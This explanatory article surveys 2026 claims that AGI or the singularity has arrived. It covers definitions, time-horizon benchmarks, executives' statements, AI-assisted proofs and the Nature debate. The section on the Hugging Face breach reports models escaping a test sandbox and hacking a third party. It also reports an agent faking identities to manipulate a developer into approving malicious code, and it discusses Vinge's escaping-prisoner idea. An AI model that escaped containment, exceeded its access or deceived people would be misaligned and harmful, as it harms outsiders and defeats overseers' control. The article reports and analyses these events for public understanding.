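# Claims that AGI or the singularity has already arrived, and what the trends in AI coding benchmarks say about them

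## What "singularity", "AGI" and "time horizon" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through AI improving itself, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work a human can. In 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, claimed that the singularity had arrived, as Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports. Others in the field conclude that AGI is close by extending the upward trend in time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. "Singularity" and "AGI" each have several meanings that are not fully consistent.

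### The singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his 1958 memoir of his late friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Writers often credit von Neumann with the idea because of this sentence, but the wording is Ulam's summary, and he did not say which of them used the term. He also gave no date for the conversation and did not mention intelligent machines.

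In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

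Good's argument shows that such a machine could design a better successor, but not that the gains would stay the same size, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) stated the missing condition by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.8 of another, one initial improvement yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, a total that levels off at five. If each leads to 1.1 others, the total grows until it meets some physical limit. Good's definition doesn't settle whether the real figure is above or below 1.

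The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once such intelligence drives progress, he reasoned, progress will speed up and produce still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He compared the change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran those experiments much faster would outpace people in the same way. He concluded that the singularity is a point past which existing models of the future stop working, an idea now associated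 with the word.

Vinge also thought that people would lose control. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" to offer the jailers that would happen to set the prisoner free. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted versions. He did allow that the singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and its progress would level off before anything "woke up", leaving very powerful machines but no runaway.

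Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, uses the term differently in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), to mean the merger of people with AI. He predicts that around 2045, tiny devices will connect the brain to computing power in the cloud and multiply human intelligence millions of times over. Unlike Vinge, he expects human minds to improve quickly enough to adapt to the change as it happens, though he writes that it is beyond present understanding.

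"Singularity" can mean at least four things: runaway self-improvement, a future that nobody can predict, the loss of human control, or the merger of humans with machines. Any of them could happen without the others. A company might hand its research to AI systems that improve at a runaway pace in a data centre that its staff can still switch off. Brain implants might spread over a century of ordinary growth. An AI system well short of human ability might escape its operators' control because they secured it badly. Yudkowsky sorted the literature into three schools (accelerating change, an unpredictable "event horizon" and the intelligence explosion) and observed that their modest claims support one another while their strong claims conflict. For example, extrapolating today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future stays predictable and that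 self-improvement never changes the trend.

This matters for the claims of 2026 because evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in August 2026, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that so far as he knew, none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it. He then went through the usual meanings and denied that the singularity had arrived in any of those senses.

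### Artificial general intelligence

AGI began as a term used by a small group of researchers in the 1990s, when the field was out of favour and, as one of them recalls, people who talked of building real thinking machines were seen as cranks. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by George Musser, describes how the meaning has shifted since then. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and the level of intelligence is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them for almost anything. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean a system that is both general and better than humans, which the earlier researchers would have called artificial superintelligence.

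The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, whose Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one, or whether "work" includes nursing and bricklaying or only desk work. OpenAI has not kept to this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention economic value.

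A second group of definitions uses cognitive tasks instead of economic value, and describes AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. These include many tasks that nobody pays for, such as learning a card game from a friend or remembering last month's conversation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which calls the companies' definitions political instruments, says Google DeepMind's version refers to "most cognitive tasks".

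Forecasters need a definition that a panel can later judge to have been met or not, and this tends to make their definitions stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, used a definition in a 2026 survey that requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI that fell short in even one of these occupations would not qualify.

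A hypothetical program works entirely through a computer and, without supervision, outperforms the average programmer, bookkeeper, translator, call-centre worker and many others. Those jobs account for 60 per cent of all wages. But the program retains nothing from one week to the next, so it never learns a workplace the way a new employee does, and it cannot pick up an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. If work is measured by wages and the comparison is with average workers, the program meets OpenAI's Charter definition. It fails the test of almost all cognitive tasks, because remembering and learning are cognitive tasks. It also fails the forecasters' test, because beating the average bookkeeper falls far short of beating the best tenth of bookkeepers. If the jobs accounted for only 45 per cent of wages, because care work and construction made up more of the economy, the same program would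 fail the Charter definition too.

One such dispute began in 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a new model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, so more test results could not have ended the argument. The paper also notes that a survey two decades ago had already gathered more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

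*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It splits general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on a standard psychological theory of human cognition, and adapts psychometric tests to each. Its co-authors include Marcus as well as people far more impressed by current AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5, with a very uneven profile and a critical weakness in long-term memory. Both models are now old. The unevenness is the more useful finding, because the overall score can rise without any improvement in the weakest ability, which a given job may depend on.

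### Benchmarks, agents and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different AI systems can take the same test. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions. The ARC-AGI tests present unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the system must work out. Humans generally score close to 100 per cent on the latest of these tests. Live Science gave the top AI score on 24 July 2026 as 30.2 per cent, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded more than double that for a newer model in early September. Most benchmark scores have a ceiling. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer show which is better or how fast they are improving.

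Many newer benchmarks test AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it act. The model receives a goal, issues a command such as "open this file" or "run these tests", receives the result as text, and issues the next command, until the task is finished or abandoned. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, because one may give it better tools or a better record of what it has already tried.

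The time horizon avoids the ceiling of 100 per cent by measuring the difficulty of tasks instead of the share a system solves. If skilled people need two hours for a certain kind of programming task and an agent succeeds at such tasks half the time, its 50 per cent time horizon is two hours. The agent itself may take five minutes or all night, and because half its attempts fail, people can't rely on it to complete two-hour tasks unsupervised. At a stricter success rate, such as 80 per cent, the same agent has a shorter horizon. The research organisation METR makes the best-known chart of time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Most of these tasks come from software work.

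### Exponential growth

Arguments from that chart depend on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Here is an invented example in which the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months.

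| Years elapsed | Time horizon | Height on the logarithmic chart (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 6 |
| 4 | 256 hours | 8 |

After ten years the horizon would be about a million hours, or roughly 500 years of full-time work. The formula gives a finite number for every date, unlike a function such as 1/(T − t), which has a true singularity at t = T. Growth can behave like 1/(T − t) if each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil likewise says that exponential growth does not imply infinity, and that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor in his own forecast. His main chart, which shows the computing power that a dollar buys, is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He puts the gain since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, or a little over thirteen doublings.

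An exponential curve also has no bend where slow growth turns into fast growth. In the table, the horizon grows every year by three times its value at the start of that year. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on such a curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is poor evidence that we are at one. A straight line on METR's chart can support a forecast of when AI will complete tasks of a given length. To forecast AGI or a singularity from that line, a forecaster must also say what task length would count, and why success at software tasks of that length would mean AI could do the rest of human work too.

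People who argue over these questions in 2026 broadly hold one of three positions. Some say that the singularity has begun or that AGI already exists. Others say that neither has happened yet, but that the trend in time horizons puts AGI months or a few years away. A third group says that AGI is still years off, because today's systems do very well at coding and mathematical proof but much less well at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Marcus, who is in the third group, does not rule out superintelligence but thinks it probably will not arrive this decade.

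## The claim that the singularity has begun

The best-known people to say that the singularity has begun, or nearly begun, have all led AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They made these claims between June 2025 and November 2026, mostly in short reactions to recent news, and the claims differ a good deal.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis said

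In June 2025 Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that the transformation will happen gradually, as people come to treat each improvement in AI as routine. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory and notes that it never defines its main term.

Musk's claim of January 2026 followed excitement about AI coding tools over the Christmas holiday. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that such tools had let him finish more projects in one holiday than in a decade. Musk replied that 2026 was the year of the singularity, as the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports in *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026). He also wrote that month, "We have entered the Singularity". On 31 January he called Moltbook, a new social network on which AI agents post messages to one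 another, "the very early stages of the singularity", adding that humanity was still using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautions that people may have written or prompted some of the network's most sensational posts.

Hassabis chose a weaker phrase when he ended Google's annual developer event in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. His reasons were that agents and coding were starting to work properly and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he said at the same event that full AGI was a very few years away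 and that he expected fast, incremental improvement instead of one decisive day.

In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," and added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without taking it seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) places the remark days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Musk repeated his own claim at about the same time, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in. On 22 November he went further, writing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" in reply to a post about a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and offered no evidence.

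Musk's and Altman's other statements narrow down what they could mean by the singularity. In the same month as his first claim, Musk told an audience at Davos that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026), which implies that it had not yet done so. He has also said that people may lose control of AI within the next ten years, as Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports. Altman predicted in 2025 that AI would overtake people in every field by 2030, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). So neither man can consistently mean that machines already exceed people at everything, and Musk can't consistently mean that people have already lost control of AI. These statements don't describe a merger of humans and machines either. The remaining interpretation is that runaway self-improvement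 has begun, and perhaps also that the future has become hard to foresee.

The educator Stefan Bauschard makes a fuller argument for that reading in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026). He reasons that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of it to build better AI, which is the loop that "singularity" has always referred to. He grants that nobody has independently checked several of the results he lists, and says his case rests on the pattern. That makes it harder to dismiss, since showing that one announcement was hype would not discredit the others. The case also depends on whether the new knowledge that AI produces does help people build better AI.

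### Programmers' experience

Holz was one of several programmers who described a sudden change that winter. *AGI* (Twyman, 2026) relays a 2 January post in which a Google engineer reported giving three paragraphs of instructions to Claude, an AI model made by Google's rival Anthropic, and getting a solution in an hour to a problem that had taken a year. The post received seven million views. Co-founders of xAI and OpenAI had praised the same model in late December. These people know how much effort the work normally takes, and they were praising a competitor's product, so self-promotion is a poor explanation for what they said.

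Their accounts are still a poor measure of how much faster software work has become. If Holz's holiday lasted two weeks, finishing more in it than in ten years implies a speed-up of more than 260 times. Studies of coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot found that developers finished tasks 26 to 55 per cent faster, according to Kikar HaShabbat. Those assistants did less than the agents of late 2025, which explains part of the gap. Another part probably comes from what each figure counts. A founder has few hours for side projects, so a tool that turns an evening's attention into a working program can let him finish far more of them without making his company's main product arrive much sooner.

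A larger problem for the claim is that a program written over a holiday doesn't usually make the next AI model better. Runaway self-improvement requires the same gain in AI research, and the improved models then have to produce further gains. Anthropic says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all of the company's research and engineering. But people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes. Programmers' accounts have little to do with human control and nothing to do with merging with machines. They do convey a sense that the future has become impossible to predict (Holz felt that nothing was going to be the same), but people could feel this way at almost any rate of progress.

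Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) that the loop cannot be closing. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does. To make it smarter, a company must start another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of chips.

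This is a sound objection to the idea of a program rewriting itself overnight, but a runaway doesn't require that. Good's argument was about machines designing better machines, and a model with fixed weights could still write the code, produce the data and choose the experiments for its successor. The improvement would happen between generations. Riemer and Peter accept that models already do some of this work, but object that people start every round of development. Their argument therefore depends on how much of each round people still do, and that share could shrink to almost nothing even if every model's weights stayed fixed.

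### The Hugging Face breach

A cybersecurity test that went wrong at OpenAI prompted much of the talk in July. Two of the company's models got out of the sealed environment they were supposed to work in, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to look for material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI described the attack as the first of its kind. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which an Anthropic agent in an unusually permissive test invented identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code.

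The breach bears on one of the four meanings, the loss of human control. It supports that idea because the models breached a company that had no part in the test, and their operators had not intended or foreseen this. The breach resembles Vinge's example of a confined prisoner who is cleverer than the jailers expect. People who worried about such escapes used to argue from thought experiments, and they can now cite an actual case.

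Marcus argues that the escape does not make the system uncontrollable, because a person at OpenAI launched the test, the company ran it without its ordinary safeguards, and a physical firewall would have stopped it. He adds that people can still switch the system off. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control would be only one part of a singularity, and that the other part would be systems that set their own goals and sustain themselves. The OpenAI models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Riemer and Peter call the episode a gross failure of security at OpenAI, and complain that talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts blame from the engineers to the technology.

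Marcus and Jackson are right that this was not a permanent loss of control. But the off switch protects people only if they notice the problem in time and are willing to use it, and Marcus himself says that greed is the main reason nobody switches the systems off. Jackson's point about goals is also only partly reassuring, because a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved can do plenty of damage without any goal of its own. Still, the breach provides little evidence about runaway improvement, since the models did not change and nothing they took made a better model.

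### Three results in mathematics

The best evidence for the claim comes from mathematics, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever announced it. Three results from autumn 2026 matter most, and outsiders have checked some more thoroughly than others.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, but it is unrelated to the technological singularity. According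 to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the answer after 88 hours, which is roughly a century of running time for a single agent.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In late November the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Credit for the proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related fluid problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI reached its answer by the approach the two men had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims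 Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others allege that OpenAI drew on unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. The dispute affects how much of the discovery belongs to the AI, but not whether the proof is right.

The second result, which OpenAI released in October, is about how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method needs about n³ arithmetic operations for two n × n tables. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that some method can get arbitrarily close to. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply tables split into 2 × 2 blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the trick again inside each block gives

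ω ≤ log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81.

The record before October was about 2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method, 7 with Strassen's, about 5.2 at the previous record and about 4.8 at the new bound.

Several mathematicians have reproduced this argument and gone beyond it, so the result has been checked more thoroughly than the other two. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, rewrote the proof within weeks and extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, reached the same general bound with a different main tool. OpenAI's argument showed that fast methods exist without constructing them. *Matrix Multiplication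 from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a fixed recipe of Strassen's kind whose exponent comes as close to 9/4 as one likes. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) derives the bound again and says that, with care, it also holds for methods that use only whole-number coefficients.

The third result is the one Musk was responding to in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved it after about six weeks of work with Claude. He posted a four-page note and the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

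Lean can confirm that each step follows from the one before, but people must still check that the code states the right problem and hides no extra assumptions, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained on the day. A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. They had used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's wording of the problem with the library's version, and had run the proof through separate checkers, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

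In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, which normally requires publication and then two years of scrutiny. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis now looks about as well established as a computer check can make it, but mathematicians have hardly begun to understand why it is true. Other announcements from the same weeks are still only claims. They include six papers produced by Google's agents, which no outside expert had checked by 28 November, according to Bauschard.

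These results refute the old complaint that AI only rearranges what people already know. They also show research ability, which a self-improving system would need most. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the Riemann proof that machines are becoming smarter than the best human experts, and said that AI research itself could now be automated, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. But Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his own knowledge of the mathematics.

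The matrix bound is the only one of the three results with an obvious route back into AI, since much of AI models' computing time goes to multiplying matrices. Even this result does not yet feed back into AI. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger and ignores constant factors, so a method with a lower exponent can be slower at every size anyone uses. Amanov and colleagues also proved that the present ingredients cannot bring the bound below 9/4, so going lower will take a new idea from a person or a machine. In Yudkowsky's terms, this improvement does not by itself lead to another of the same kind.

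The Riemann proof is more suggestive if the singularity means an unpredictable future. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had improved an old result about the Riemann hypothesis, and said it did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. Three months later one of its employees had a proof. The August forecast may still have been right about those methods, but a company with unusually good information about its own model gave no hint that a proof was coming. This shows how hard it has become to predict progress in pure mathematics, where a computer can check whether each of the AI's attempts has worked, but it doesn't show that events in general have become unpredictable.

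The proof also does not establish Musk's "super intelligence", if the word means Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would outdo people at every intellectual activity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also prints a reader's objection that the teenager has had seventeen years of training. The objection is fair about the twenty hours, but it does not address LeCun's main point that excellence at proofs has not brought ordinary physical skills.

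### Whether anyone would notice

Riemer and Peter reject the comparison with human intelligence. They argue that people learn through a living body with needs, which language models lack, so humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI is now "smarter than humans", but a weaker one to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That requires AI to surpass people only at designing AI systems, which it could do even if it were very unlike us and failed at other tasks.

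The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote early and influential work on superintelligence, takes a position between the two camps. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but says it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills on the job. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his comment to Business Insider that working with current AI is like having a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom every day is the first day. This matters for self-improvement because much of a researcher's value comes from remembering months of failures. Notes and files outside the model can preserve some of that memory from one day to the next, but it isn't clear how much.

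Bostrom also doubts that people would recognise the crossing. Someone who falls into a large black hole notices no change on passing its event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns. If the singularity is like this, an ordinary-looking world is weak evidence that it has not begun. Marcus offers this kind of evidence when he points out that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. Rehiring counts against the idea that AI can already do most jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a feedback loop has started inside a few laboratories.

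The black-hole comparison doesn't support Altman's and Musk's claims either. If the crossing would feel like nothing, their own sense of being in the singularity can't show whether they are. Altman's gradual version is also hard to disprove, because if the transformation can begin with people in control and daily life unchanged, almost any new capability will look like confirmation. Physicists outside a black hole can at least calculate where its horizon is. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

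### The speakers' records and interests

Musk has been wrong about such dates before. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. When 2025 ended without AGI, he moved the date to 2026. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) adds that every year from 2019 to 2025, he promised fully self-driving Teslas by the end of that year.

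All three men also gain if people believe them. Electrek argues that Tesla's market value of about $1.5 trillion depends entirely on investors seeing it as an AI and robotics company while its car sales are falling. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman spoke in July, and Hassabis made his remark on stage at a product launch. The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Alpöge acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically.

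These facts are good reasons to give the speakers' word little weight. Musk's errors have all been too early, so his saying that something has arrived is barely evidence that it has. People with a commercial interest in the claim would probably make it whether or not it was true. But neither point weakens the evidence the speakers cite. The outside mathematicians who rederived the 9/4 bound didn't need to trust OpenAI, and the checks on the Riemann proof would have given the same result if Anthropic had no shares to sell. Commercial interest also doesn't reliably predict what people will say. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy, has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, but he dismissed the talk of a singularity as "made up".

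## The claim that AGI has already been built

Jensen Huang dismisses talk of a singularity, but in September 2026 he announced that AGI had arrived. These views are consistent because "AGI" refers to a level of ability and "singularity" to a rate of change. A program that matched an ordinary educated adult at mental work might still be poor at designing AI systems. Seven months before Huang's announcement, academics had published the most careful argument that AGI already exists.

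### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work on machine learning, linguistics and data science. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had made an earlier form of the argument about the much weaker models of 2023.

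Chen and his colleagues adopt the definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concede, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one.

Much of the argument then consists of rejecting requirements that people add to this definition. Johnson, writing for the authors' university, lists them. General intelligence does not require perfection, since few experts know everything even in their own field, or universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does or exceed human ability. The remaining requirements are breadth, meaning competence in many domains from mathematics to practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. The authors want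 to hold machines to the standard that people apply to one another, which is to infer understanding from what someone says and does, without looking inside their head.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three grades by how demanding it is. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the kind of ability Turing's imitation game tests. In March 2025 other researchers at their university found that people playing this game judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did real people. The expert grade includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the expert grade, and that the highest cannot be a condition for general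 intelligence because hardly any human reaches it. The proofs of autumn 2026 brought AI close to the highest grade, though only in mathematics.

The comparison with individual people makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people can learn skills they lack. A nurse who knows no law can't draft a contract, but she could learn to in a few years, and that ability to learn is part of what makes her intelligence general. A machine that fails at a task is comparable to her only if it can learn the task too, and a list of tasks it already does well doesn't show that it can.

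### Objections to the argument

Critics say that language models need vastly more examples than a child does to learn something. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of a finished skill, but most jobs keep requiring people to learn new things, and the slower learner would fall further behind with each of them.

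They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also imagine an alien that communicates by radio, and people would surely call such an alien intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it bias when critics bring up human abilities that involve movement. Story is right that the alien could be intelligent without meeting their definition. Another commenter, Will Conner, said that people who think intelligence needs a body are usually concerned with the ability to learn from one's surroundings, which Hawking had. An AI agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages gets some of this feedback, so Conner's objection applies more to a chatbot than to an agent.

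The authors also accept that present models do not form independent goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering every question correctly but speaking only when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals when circumstances change. Whether the oracle counts as intelligent seems to depend on how one uses the word. But it clearly could not run a shop, so the comparison does little to show that present models meet definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work.

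The authors compare hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, to people's false memories and cognitive biases. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which parts of an answer are shaky, while a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. If so, the two kinds of error differ in practice even when equally frequent, because a colleague can check the doubtful parts of the professor's answer and trust the rest.

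Other critics reject the idea of judging intelligence by behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table large enough to hold a good answer to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin knows that such a table would be too big to build, and says that his point is conceptual. The example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. It leaves open how strong the evidence from behaviour is for systems that people can build, which have to produce their answers without storing them all.

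In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat people and language models as two equally mysterious black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. He would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism could not explain its cognitive behaviour. This condition is strange, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained human thought. Bergen also disputes that the explanation exists. He told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, and knowing what a system was trained to do does not explain how it does it.

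Philosophers writing in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) revived the complaint that models can interpolate between examples they have seen but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One participant replied that this distinction explains little, because in data with very many dimensions almost every new input lies outside the range of the examples.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their reply in *Nature* and accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term used to mean robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on known tasks don't establish this. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the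 pigeons reasoned abstractly. They also cite a recent study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often withheld judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

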